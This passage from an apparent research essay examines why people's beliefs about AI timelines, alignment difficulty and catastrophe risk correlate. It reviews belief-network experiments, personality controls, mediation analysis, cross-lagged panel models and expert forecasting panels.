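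The factor model predicts no change in other beliefs, but it can also accommodate the opposite result. Someone who becomes convinced that advanced AI is close might become more anxious in general, and that anxiety could change their other beliefs. If beliefs can affect the outlook that produces them, researchers can no longer use spillover to distinguish the two models.

Detecting spillover takes a large sample. If a message raises the target belief by 0.2 standard deviations, the network in this example predicts that each of the other beliefs will rise by only about 0.1. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, comparing only the answers given after the message would miss a difference that small nearly 40% of the time. Also using answers from before the message would reduce that to about 4%, if the before and after answers correlate at 0.8.

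### Predicting which attitudes will move

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, used a design of this kind in two experiments on Americans' political attitudes, recruiting 3,004 people for the first and 2,999 for the second. They measured attitudes in a first session and used the answers to estimate a network for the whole sample. They then used the network to predict which attitudes would change and by how much, and preregistered these predictions. In a second session, they randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of two attempts at persuasion. One was about banking in both experiments, and the other was about terrorism in the first experiment and crime in the second.

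The persuasion attempts changed the attitudes they targeted and some others. Attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more, and their changes generally went along with changes in the target. Brandt told Grossmann that the spillovers were "not big" because they were secondary effects of persuasion that was itself modest. He added that simulated networks often show little spillover even though their parts influence each other, because the surrounding attitudes hold each other in place.

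The results are better evidence for a network than a good fit to one survey, because the predictions came before the data. But a message about terrorism might also make people feel more threatened in general, and this feeling could change several attitudes directly. A single outlook can even make attitudes that are closer to the target change more. Suppose that the target has a loading of 0.9 on the outlook and three other attitudes have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If a message raises the outlook by half a standard deviation, the results are:

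| Loading of the other attitude | Partial correlation with the target | Change after the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The attitudes with the strongest links to the target change most because they depend most on the outlook. Their changes will also correlate with changes in the target, since the outlook affects both.

Comparing messages with different targets can separate these explanations. If every message works through one outlook, the other attitudes should change in the same proportions whichever attitude the message targets. In a network, a message about terrorism should mainly affect attitudes connected to terrorism, and a message about banking those connected to banking. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's data suit this comparison because their design includes both kinds of message. If the two patterns differed, that would rule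 out a single outlook, though one outlook on security and another on economics could still explain the difference.

Other experiments have found little sign of spillover. They include Coppock and Green's persuasion experiments and *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* (2025), an experiment on Americans' beliefs about inequality and social mobility.

A Dutch study, *Tailored interventions into broad attitude networks towards the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chambon, Dalege and colleagues, 2022), shows how hard it is to change only one part of a network. The researchers estimated a network from the answers of 6,093 people and later showed participants news headlines and invented survey results designed to raise or lower particular beliefs.

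Trust in the authorities and others handling the pandemic had many strong connections in the network. Messages about trust changed trust, support for the pandemic measures, and beliefs about how well other people were complying. Beliefs about compliance had fewer and weaker connections, and messages about compliance changed only those beliefs. Both results fit the expectation that changing a well-connected belief has wider effects.

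Messages about the economic consequences of the pandemic, by contrast, affected people's worries and negative feelings but did not significantly change how serious people thought the consequences were for themselves and those close to them. The messages may have alarmed people directly, rather than through the belief they were meant to change.

Chambon and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to participants who correctly answered a question about the message they had read. Of those told compliance was low, 93% answered correctly, compared with 56% of those told it was high. People who already thought compliance was poor may have been more likely to misremember the message that it was high. If so, excluding people who answered incorrectly would make the groups differ in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent.

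### The belief system of one person

Network theories are about connections in one person's mind, but most of the networks that researchers estimate come from differences between people. The two can disagree. Suppose that 80% of the variance in answers about T and C comes from lasting differences between people, which correlate at 0.5, and that 20% comes from temporary ups and downs in each person's views. A single survey will find a correlation of

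0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × the correlation within a person

If a person's views on T and C vary independently from month to month, the correlation in the survey is 0.40. If they tend to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.5, the survey correlation is still 0.30, because lasting differences between people almost hide the changes within each person.

Brandt told Grossmann that when he and a colleague followed the same people for years, correlations from a single survey closely resembled the correlations between people's long-term averages. He therefore thinks that single-survey correlations mostly show where the divisions in a society are, and that researchers cannot use them to infer how one person's attitudes affect each other. This seems to conflict with his experiments with Turner-Zwinkels, in which a network for the whole sample helped predict individual change. Perhaps people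 learn to connect their own attitudes partly from the divisions they see around them.

Brandt measures the connections between one person's attitudes by asking about them directly. In his *conceptual similarity task*, people see pairs of political positions and rate how likely someone who holds one is to hold the other. In one version, that someone is an average American. In the other, people imagine holding the first position themselves and rate how likely they would be to hold the second. Each person gives between 70 and 100 ratings to cover ten or eleven attitudes, which yields a separate network for each person.

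Brandt accepts that these ratings partly reflect what people know about politics, but recalls a correlation of only about 0.3 with political knowledge. People also tend to hold similar positions on issues they rate as connected, and their ratings are fairly stable over a week.

Some of the connections between beliefs come from other people. In one experiment, Brandt told participants that either Democrats or Republicans supported a farm subsidy policy that the participants knew little about. They then saw the policy as connected to that party and to almost all the other attitudes in the task. People may therefore learn connections from a group and then use them to infer one belief from another.

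The individual networks vary widely. For most people, attitudes to the parties have the strongest connections to everything else, but for about 40% some other attitude does. A network estimated for the whole population would hide this minority.

If connected beliefs hold each other in place, well-connected beliefs should be more stable, and people with densely connected networks should change their minds less. Cassario and Brandt (2024), in *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems*, tested these predictions in samples of 598 and 1,156 Americans surveyed more than once. Well-connected attitudes were more stable, but the results for densely connected networks were mixed. This stability is weak evidence that connections cause it, since people may hold on to party loyalties for other reasons. In earlier experiments by Brandt and Vallabha, well-connected attitudes were no harder to change through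 persuasion than others. Cassario and Brandt suggest this may be because those experiments left out political identities.

Conflict between the beliefs in a network should also make them more likely to change. *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs to explain belief change* (Dalege and van der Does, 2022) estimated how much people's beliefs about genetically modified food or childhood vaccines conflicted with each other. More conflict predicted more change by the next survey, with a correlation of 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how much people changed. Conflict predicted change within a single survey session somewhat better.

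Researchers could easily adapt Brandt's task to AI by asking experts to imagine that they expect AGI within five years, and then to rate how likely they would be to think that alignment is hard. If safety researchers and sceptics see few connections between the beliefs that separate them, their communities or temperaments explain the cluster better than inference does. If they see strong connections, inference becomes more plausible, but the ratings could still reflect what the experts have noticed about their colleagues.

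## Do personality and thinking style account for the cluster?

If a temperament produces people's beliefs about AI, the correlations between those beliefs should shrink once researchers control for it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who ran the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, suggested that conscientiousness, openness to experience or trust in arguments with many steps might separate the concerned from the sceptics, but they did not test this. Field's survey did not measure personality.

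### Holding a trait fixed

Suppose two cruxes, "advanced AI comes soon" (T) and "alignment is hard" (A), correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.3 with neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and low. The partial correlation between T and A with neuroticism fixed is

(0.5 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.41 / 0.91 = 0.45

If two beliefs correlate at 0.50 and each correlates at 0.3 with neuroticism, the trait accounts for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the 0.50, or 18%. Among equally neurotic people, the beliefs would still correlate at about 0.45, nine tenths of the original. The correlation falls by about 10% rather than 18% because holding neuroticism constant also removes some of the variation in each belief, so the remaining 0.41 is divided by 0.91 instead of 1.

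To explain the whole correlation, the trait would have to contribute 0.50, which means correlating with both beliefs at √0.5, or about 0.71.

| Trait's correlation with each belief | T with A, trait fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.71 | 0 |

Random error in the trait measure makes the trait look less important than it is, but correcting for this usually changes little. If the measure has a reliability of 0.7, the trait's true correlation with each belief is 0.3 / √0.7 = 0.36, and the partial correlation between the beliefs falls from 0.45 to 0.43. With a reliability of 0.5, the partial correlation falls to 0.39. For neuroticism to explain the entire correlation between the beliefs, the reliability would have to be 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18, which is very low even for a short questionnaire.

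Traits that each explain little of the correlation between two beliefs can together explain most of it. Suppose the beliefs correlate at 0.5. Five unrelated traits that each correlate at 0.3 with both beliefs would together account for 0.45 of that and leave a partial correlation of 0.09. If each trait correlated at 0.15 instead, they would account for 0.11 and leave a partial correlation of 0.44. Researchers therefore need to test traits together before concluding that personality matters little.

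A fall in the correlation can also have more than one explanation. Someone who concludes that a catastrophe is near may become anxious and so score higher on neuroticism. Holding neuroticism fixed would then remove part of the correlation even though the trait caused neither belief.

### Keeping AI out of the trait measure

The test is circular if the trait questionnaire asks about AI. A scale of "technological pessimism" that includes worry about machines escaping control will correlate strongly with the belief that catastrophe is likely, because it partly measures that belief. Controlling for the scale would then make the cluster disappear without showing that anything outside the cluster caused it.

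Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) used measures of this kind in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, a survey of 159 Americans about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. One statement on their fear scale is about AI becoming uncontrollable, which many people would call a catastrophe. The scale suits a study of how feelings about AI relate to attitudes to AI, but it can't measure temperament.

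It would be better to ask people how often they expect things to go wrong in their own lives, or to give them reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Puzzles also avoid the effect of a habit of agreeing with statements. Most personality questionnaires use the same agree-or-disagree scales as questions about AI, so this habit can make a trait correlate with every belief at once.

### Does the trait work through a premise?

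The adjustment above treats the trait as a separate influence on each belief. But an anxious person might find it easier to believe that alignment is hard, and then infer from this that catastrophe is likely (D → A → C). Temperament and inference would both play a part. Mediation analysis estimates how much of a trait's effect on the bottom-line estimate passes through a premise:

1. Predict the premise from the trait. Call the slope a.
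2. Predict the bottom-line estimate from the premise and the trait together. Call the slope of the premise b. The slope of the trait is its *direct effect*.
3. Multiply a by b to get the *indirect effect*, the part that passes through the premise.

If neuroticism correlates at 0.3 with both beliefs about alignment (A) and the estimate of catastrophe (C), and A correlates with C at 0.5, then the effect of neuroticism on A (a) is 0.30 in standard units. The effect of A on C with neuroticism held constant (b) is 0.45. The indirect effect is 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.14, and the direct effect is 0.16. Nearly half of neuroticism's effect on the estimate of catastrophe appears to pass through beliefs about alignment.

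This conclusion is causal only under an assumption that the political scientist Kosuke Imai and colleagues call *sequential ignorability*, which has two parts. Among people with the same measured background, nothing unmeasured may affect both the trait and the two beliefs. Among people who also have the same level of the trait, nothing unmeasured may affect both the premise and the bottom-line estimate. The second part fails if a community teaches its members both beliefs, or if people infer the premise from the bottom-line estimate.

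John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha objected in 2010 that the second part is rarely believable, even in experiments. A researcher can assign a treatment at random, but people still arrive at the mediator (here, the premise) for their own reasons, which may also affect the outcome. A survey about temperament doesn't assign the trait at random either.

They also pointed out that effects differ between people. Suppose that for half the population neuroticism raises A by 0.6 but A has no effect on C, while for the other half neuroticism has no effect on A but A raises C by 0.9. The average effects are 0.30 and 0.45, and multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 0.14, even though neuroticism does not affect C through A in anyone.

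Imai and colleagues replied to such criticism by arguing that any causal claim about something researchers have not randomised needs an assumption. If researchers state the assumption openly, critics can say where it fails, and researchers can work out how badly it would have to fail to change the result. In their sensitivity analysis, ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on the premise and those on the outcome. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. In the example, the indirect effect changes with ρ as follows.

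| ρ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.07 |

The indirect effect falls to zero when ρ reaches 0.45, the partial correlation between A and C with the trait held fixed. To produce a ρ that high, one unmeasured influence would have to correlate at about 0.67 with both beliefs among people with the same level of the trait. Pooling different communities in one sample could produce much of that ρ. In the earlier calculation with Field's averages, pooling alone produced a correlation of 0.34 when safety researchers made up half the sample. A ρ of 0.34 would cut the indirect effect here from 0.14 to 0.04.

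Sensitivity analysis partly addresses the objection by showing which results a weak confounder could overturn, but it can't show how strong the real confounders are. Experimentally changing people's belief in the premise would help only if nothing else changed with it.

Mediation analysis doesn't reveal the order of the variables either. Coelho and colleagues proposed that feelings about the singularity shape people's views of its consequences, which then shape their attitudes to AI. Feelings correlate at 0.62 with expecting good consequences and at 0.57 with favourable attitudes, and expecting good consequences correlates with favourable attitudes at 0.58. These correlations give an indirect effect of 0.23 from feelings to attitudes through expected consequences. If expected consequences shape feelings instead, the indirect effect on attitudes is 0.21, so the data support both orders about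 equally well.

In their full model, which also includes fear and corrects for measurement error, the estimated indirect effect of feelings through positive consequences is 0.33. The estimated total effect of fear on attitudes to AI is positive, at 0.32, although fearful people had less favourable attitudes (a correlation of −0.30). Fear and feelings overlap heavily, so it is hard to say what it means to vary one while the other stays the same.

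### Traits and several beliefs at once

Very few studies have measured a trait alongside more than one belief about AI risk. None appears to have compared people's scores on a reasoning test or a general optimism scale with their beliefs about all three of timelines, alignment difficulty and catastrophe.

The nearest thing to a test of thinking style comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 169 participants on the 38 questions that had resolved and compared the scores with their forecasts of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Even if accuracy really correlated at 0.15 with forecasts of each of two risks, which is about the highest value a sample of this size can't rule out, it would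 add only 0.02 to the correlation between those forecasts.

That makes forecasting skill a poor candidate for the common cause, with two reservations. First, a score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Second, some of those questions were about AI, so participants who expected fast AI progress gained points for a belief that belongs to the cluster. On four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. This could have hidden a real tendency for skilled forecasters to be less worried.

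Another measure from the tournament did correlate with the risk forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could come from a way of thinking that makes people both good judges of others and less alarmed, but the measure partly reflects the beliefs it would have to explain. People who assume that others roughly share their views will overestimate others' forecasts if their own are unusually high. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of it.

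In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) studied personality and views of ChatGPT in 472 Serbian adults with an average age of 25. Participants rated ChatGPT on several measures, including danger to humanity and risk to people's mental abilities. They also completed scales for six personality traits, authoritarianism, and social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy between groups).

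In this kind of model, multiplying a trait's direct effects on two beliefs gives the effects' contribution to the correlation between the beliefs. Authoritarianism is the only trait in the published table with an effect on both fears. The table also includes a general negative attitude to AI, a useful comparison.

| | Effect on "risk to mental abilities" | Effect on "danger to humanity" | Contribution to their correlation |
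|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism, men | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Authoritarianism, women | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Negative attitude to AI, men | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Negative attitude to AI, women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The other traits affected at most one of the two fears directly. For example, more extraverted women were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity (−0.17), and men who were more open to experience were more likely to see it as a risk to mental abilities (0.22). Traits like these can change how much someone worries about one thing without making the two fears correlate.

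Attitude to AI contributes far more, but it is itself about AI, so its contribution is weak evidence about temperament. The figures for personality may also be too low. Each of the six traits was measured with only four questions, and their internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. Jovančević and colleagues argue that this estimate understates the reliability of such short scales. Low reliability would not explain a low figure for authoritarianism, which scored 0.86. On the other hand, the researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, dropped non-significant paths after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate the effects that remain.

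In Clearer Thinking's survey of 403 Americans, 16 concerns about AI correlated at 0.48 on average (Travis M., *Study Report*). Age, gender, education, income, class, politics, religiosity, spirituality and self-reported knowledge of AI together explained 8% of the variation in people's average concern. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned. If these background characteristics affect every concern equally, holding them all fixed would lower the average correlation from 0.48 to about 0.46. The survey did not test personality, but its results make it unlikely that the public's concerns go together because of politics or religion.

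### Views of other catastrophes

A person's views on unrelated disasters could serve as a proxy for their general outlook that doesn't involve AI. In the tournament, for example, estimates of AI risk and nuclear risk were correlated. Researchers could control for participants' nuclear estimates and see how much the correlation between two beliefs about AI falls, though a habit of giving high or low numbers would also make it fall.

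*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* looks at the question through religion and culture. In its main study of 1,409 people, beliefs about the end of the world predicted how participants perceived five kinds of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological). The School of Social Ecology at the University of California, Irvine, reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it perceived greater risk and supported more extreme action. Those who thought divine forces control the end were less likely to support preventive measures.

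A single feeling of doom would not easily produce that difference, since both groups expect the world to end. Beliefs about the cause seem to matter, which looks more like inference. The measure is imperfect, however, because anyone who expects humans to end the world soon has probably thought of a way for it to happen, which may involve AI.

### Studies with one attitude score

Most research on personality and AI cannot test whether a trait explains the cluster, because it combines each person's views into one score and so cannot show how separate beliefs correlate. *Attitudes towards AI*, for instance, relates personality to a 12-item questionnaire that scores people on a single scale from aversion to enthusiasm.

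*P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that Americans who were more agreeable, less neurotic and less lonely took a more favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. The data come from June 2023. According to PsyPost, the study measured personality with the Ten Item Personality Inventory, which has two questions per trait. The result fits the idea that anxious people are gloomier about AI, but anxiety could affect their overall view without linking their beliefs about timelines to their beliefs about alignment.

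*GAAIS-J*, a Japanese version of a common questionnaire, scores positive and negative attitudes toward AI separately. Neuroticism contributes only about −0.02 to the correlation between the two scores (−0.17 × 0.14), and conscientiousness contributes the most, at −0.07 (0.30 × −0.23). All five traits together contribute about −0.20, which is probably too large because the traits overlap. Personality could therefore account for a noticeable part of a general attitude for or against AI, although no single trait accounts for much of it. Neither score measures when people expect advanced AI or how hard they think it is to align.

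### Data that could settle more

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the most suitable data available. In 2024, about 125 alignment researchers completed a personality questionnaire. They also said whether they expected AGI within five years and whether current research was on track to solve alignment. These two questions are close to T and A. AE Studio has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can calculate the correlation between the two beliefs with each trait held fixed.

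The published analysis mainly compares groups. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. Berg, who worked on the survey, also trained a model to predict researchers' views on pausing AI from their personality and values. The most useful predictor was how much they valued liberty, but the model predicted only one policy opinion.

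With 125 people, if a trait contributed 0.09 to the correlation, the estimate of that contribution would have a standard error of about 0.04. That is precise enough to rule out the trait explaining a correlation of 0.5 on its own, but not to distinguish a contribution of 0.05 from one of 0.13.

Selection could also hide a trait's influence. If anxious or open-minded people are more likely to enter the field, researchers may vary less in these traits than the general population does. If the standard deviation of a trait among researchers were 70% of its value in the population, a correlation of 0.30 with each belief would shrink to about 0.21, and the trait's contribution would fall from 0.09 to 0.05. The same might apply to the forecasting tournament, where 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suspected that the experts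 who joined were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, and proposed giving personality tests to the participants and to academics who work on other subjects. Including the second group would show whether a trait affects who takes up the subject as well as what they conclude about it.

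## What does following the same people over time show?

If the same people answer the same questions several times, a researcher can in principle control for every stable trait, including ones nobody has named. Controlling for personality accounts only for the traits the researcher measured. Repeated answers can also show the order in which beliefs change. If people infer their estimates of catastrophe (C) from their timelines (T), C should change after T does, or at the same time.

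### The cross-lagged panel model

Suppose a survey asks about T and C in January (wave 1) and again in June (wave 2). The cross-lagged panel model predicts each June answer from both January answers. In standard units:

C₂ = a × C₁ + b × T₁ + error

T₂ = c × T₁ + d × C₁ + error

The coefficients a and c show how closely people's later answers follow their earlier ones. The cross-effect b is positive if, among people who gave the same estimate of catastrophe in January, those with shorter timelines gave a higher estimate in June. A positive b looks like forward inference, and a positive d looks like reverse inference. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 articles on how pairs of variables affect each other over time, in which this model accounted for more than 90% of the analyses.

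A stable disposition can produce both cross-effects without any inference. Suppose that one fixed trait has a loading of 0.7 on T and on C in both waves, and that everything else is noise. Every pair of the four answers then correlates at 0.49, and

b = [r(T₁,C₂) − r(C₁,C₂) × r(T₁,C₁)] / [1 − r(T₁,C₁)²] = (0.49 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.33

By the same calculation, d is also 0.33. As in a single survey, C measures the trait imperfectly, so January timelines add information about it and help to predict the June estimate of catastrophe. A researcher would conclude that timelines and estimates of catastrophe influence each other, although neither affects the other.

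In real surveys, answers to the same question usually correlate more strongly over time than answers to different questions do. If T correlates with C at 0.49 as before, but each belief correlates with itself at 0.80 across the two waves, the false cross-effect falls to 0.13. With 500 respondents, it would still be more than four standard errors from zero.

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that stable traits can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about whether an effect exists, which of two effects is stronger, and even whether an effect is positive or negative. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, found in simulations with realistic assumptions that the model is very likely to produce cross-effects that don't exist, and that it sometimes underestimates real ones. *The Cross-Lagged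 Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the model to real data, using randomly selected pairs of variables with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70. As the title indicates, the model produces evidence of a causal effect for almost any such pair. It would probably do the same for T and C, whatever connects them.

### Separating stable differences from change

Hamaker and colleagues proposed the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which splits each answer into three parts:

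answer = group average in that wave + the person's stable difference from the average + a temporary deviation

Suppose the average estimate of catastrophe is 5% in January and 8% in June, and one forecaster is usually 10 points above the average. Her expected estimates are 15% and 18%. If she says 22% in June, her deviation is +4 points. The model applies the two cross-lagged equations to these deviations, so b now shows whether people whose timelines were shorter than expected for them in one wave gave higher estimates of catastrophe than expected in the next.

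In the example with a single fixed trait, the stable differences account for everything T and C have in common. The remaining deviations are unrelated, and both cross-effects are zero, as they should be.

The newer model requires at least three waves. Two waves of T and C give ten variances and covariances, and the ordinary model already uses all ten. The newer model adds three unknowns for the stable differences between people: how much they differ in T, how much they differ in C, and how far these differences go together. Three waves give 21 variances and covariances, which is enough to estimate the model's 20 unknowns. In the review that Usami cites, 39% of the 270 articles had only two waves, so they could not have used the newer model.

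The choice of model can reverse a conclusion. Usami fitted both models to six waves of data on 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota, covering how much smoking they thought they saw in films and how much they smoked. The estimated cross-effects differed between the models in size, significance and sign, and the random-intercept model fitted better.

The newer random-intercept model is also less precise, because it uses only changes within each person. *A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)* (2017), a tutorial, applies both models to antisocial behaviour and reading in 405 children. The newer model's standard errors for the four cross-effects are 1.4 to 4.5 times as large, so matching the older model's precision would take roughly 2 to 20 times as many children.

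### What the newer model can miss

Some researchers still defend the older model. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that measuring and adjusting for the likely common causes is often a reasonable alternative to random intercepts. For AI beliefs, this would mean measuring temperament, profession and community well, which few studies have done.

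*The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports another defence that is more of a problem here, which is that many theories are about lasting differences between people, and the random-intercept model excludes these when it estimates cross-effects. Suppose a researcher concluded in 2015 that AGI was close, inferred from this that catastrophe was likely, and has not changed either view since. Her estimate of catastrophe depends entirely on inference, but the model treats her views as two stable differences that happen to go together, just as it would if both came from a pessimistic temperament. A cross-effect of zero therefore means that *changes* in T did not lead to later changes in C, but it gives little evidence about how people first formed their views.

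Timing causes a further difficulty. Inference can take minutes, while survey waves are usually months apart. Suppose that whenever a person's timelines depart from their usual level, their estimate of catastrophe moves by 0.6 times as much on the same day. Half of any departure in T is still there at the next wave. C also has other influences, and the cross-effect of T on C depends on how much of *their* departures is still there:

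| Share of other influences on C remaining at the next wave | Cross-effect of T on later C |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.18 |

The values come from 0.6 × (0.5 − the share remaining). Everyone in this example infers C from T in the same way, yet the estimated effect can be positive, zero, or negative, and a negative estimate would seem to show that short timelines reassure people. The inference also makes T and C deviate together *within* each wave, but that correlation doesn't show which belief is inferred from the other.

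Random intercepts remove only what stays constant. In simulations, Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026, *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*) found that the newer model also produces false cross-effects when an influence on both variables rises and falls slowly. A few months of general alarm about AI would be such an influence. Suppose the deviations in both beliefs load 0.7 on this alarm, and its level in one wave correlates at 0.7 with its level in the next. Even if the model removed all stable differences, it would still estimate false cross-effects of 0.23 in both directions.

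Random error in the answers also biases the results. A model that estimates this error separately needs at least four waves of data, and Usami notes that it may need around ten to give stable results.

### Do people change their minds for good?

These models depend on people changing their beliefs, but most changes in survey answers may not last. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of how people answer the same question year after year. Under *active updating*, people start from their last answer and add whatever they have learned since, so changes persist. Under *settled dispositions*, each person's answers vary around a fixed level.

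Three waves can distinguish the two. Suppose someone's answer rises from 3 to 5 between the first and second waves. Active updating predicts a 5 in the third wave. Settled dispositions predict a 4, because both earlier answers are equally good evidence of the person's usual level. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight the second answer deserves relative to the first:

expected third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

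A φ of 0.5 means people return to a settled level, and a φ close to 1 means changes last. β measures how predictable the third answer is overall.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed each panel of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for about 40% of the questions, and most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

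One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If none of these changes were lasting, about 129 of the 257 would have given the new answer again in the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people as evidence of lasting change. About half of the people who really changed would have repeated the new answer anyway, so their number was probably closer to 37, which is still under 2% of the sample.

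In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed each panel separately with a different statistical method. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of 536 cases, active updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

Beliefs about AI may be among the exceptions. Attitudes to gay rights showed lasting change while political leaders were changing their positions. Confidence in the executive branch also showed lasting change, but mainly in the panel during which the presidency changed hands (φ = 0.95). The wording of that question stayed the same while the thing it referred to changed, and "AI" also refers to something quite different from one year to the next. Shorter panels may also miss slow changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites a growing body of evidence from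 longer panels that attitudes change after major life events.

The method has limitations that matter for AI. Random error pulls φ towards 0.5, which makes beliefs look more settled than they are. The constant absorbs any shift that affects everyone equally, so φ would not change if every respondent brought their timelines forward by two years.

Finding that a belief is settled suggests that much of the change between any two waves will be temporary, and that a study of how beliefs change together needs at least three waves. It does not show that a shared disposition produced the belief, because a person can have settled levels of T and C that developed separately.

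### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best source of repeated forecasts about AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Since June 2025, LEAP has surveyed 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, on a planned monthly schedule. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. In the first three waves, they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained many of their answers in writing.

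Forecasts differed little between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. Pooling these professions should therefore add less to the correlations between beliefs than pooling safety researchers with academics did in Field's survey.

Most waves cover new subjects. Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. The question was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. Respondents divided 100% probability among the levels, so each person's expected level can be calculated.

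The Forecasting Research Institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had also taken part in Wave 1, about nine months earlier.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual forecasts moved in both directions, and by more than the small average change suggests. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised theirs and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.9 points, more than twice the average rise in either group of forecasters.

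Two waves cannot show how much of that movement will last. Someone who went from 7 to 9 may have been persuaded by nine months of AI progress, or may have read the scale differently the second time. A third wave would help, because active updating predicts that this person will answer 9 again, while settled dispositions predict 8, midway between the first two answers.

Repeating this question cannot show whether beliefs move together, because that requires measuring changes in at least two beliefs in the same people. The question also measures neither T nor C very well. It resembles a timelines question, because a later AGI leaves less time for a large impact by 2040. But it does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, since an AI that cures most diseases and one that kills most people could both reach level 9.

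Wave 8 included a question about when AGI will arrive, but there is no earlier answer from the same people to compare it with. The next two waves covered other subjects, with Wave 9 on major risks and Wave 10 on benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts in Wave 9 gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. They also gave conditional forecasts.

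Repeating the AGI question from Wave 8 and the catastrophe question from Wave 9, in the same survey, would make LEAP much more informative. Changes are harder to measure than levels, because the error in both answers goes into the difference. Suppose each question has a reliability of 0.8, and answers to it correlate at 0.7 across waves. Only a third of the variation in people's changes is then real:

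(0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.33

If the true changes in T and C correlated at 0.5, the measured changes would correlate at only about 0.17. A sample of 264 would detect that correlation a little over three quarters of the time. Two more joint rounds would let researchers fit the random-intercept model, though probably not precisely.

### Forecasters who publish their changes of mind

Some forecasters keep a public record of their timelines. The best-documented timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts. Two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their timelines later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

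*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the arrival of an "automated coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

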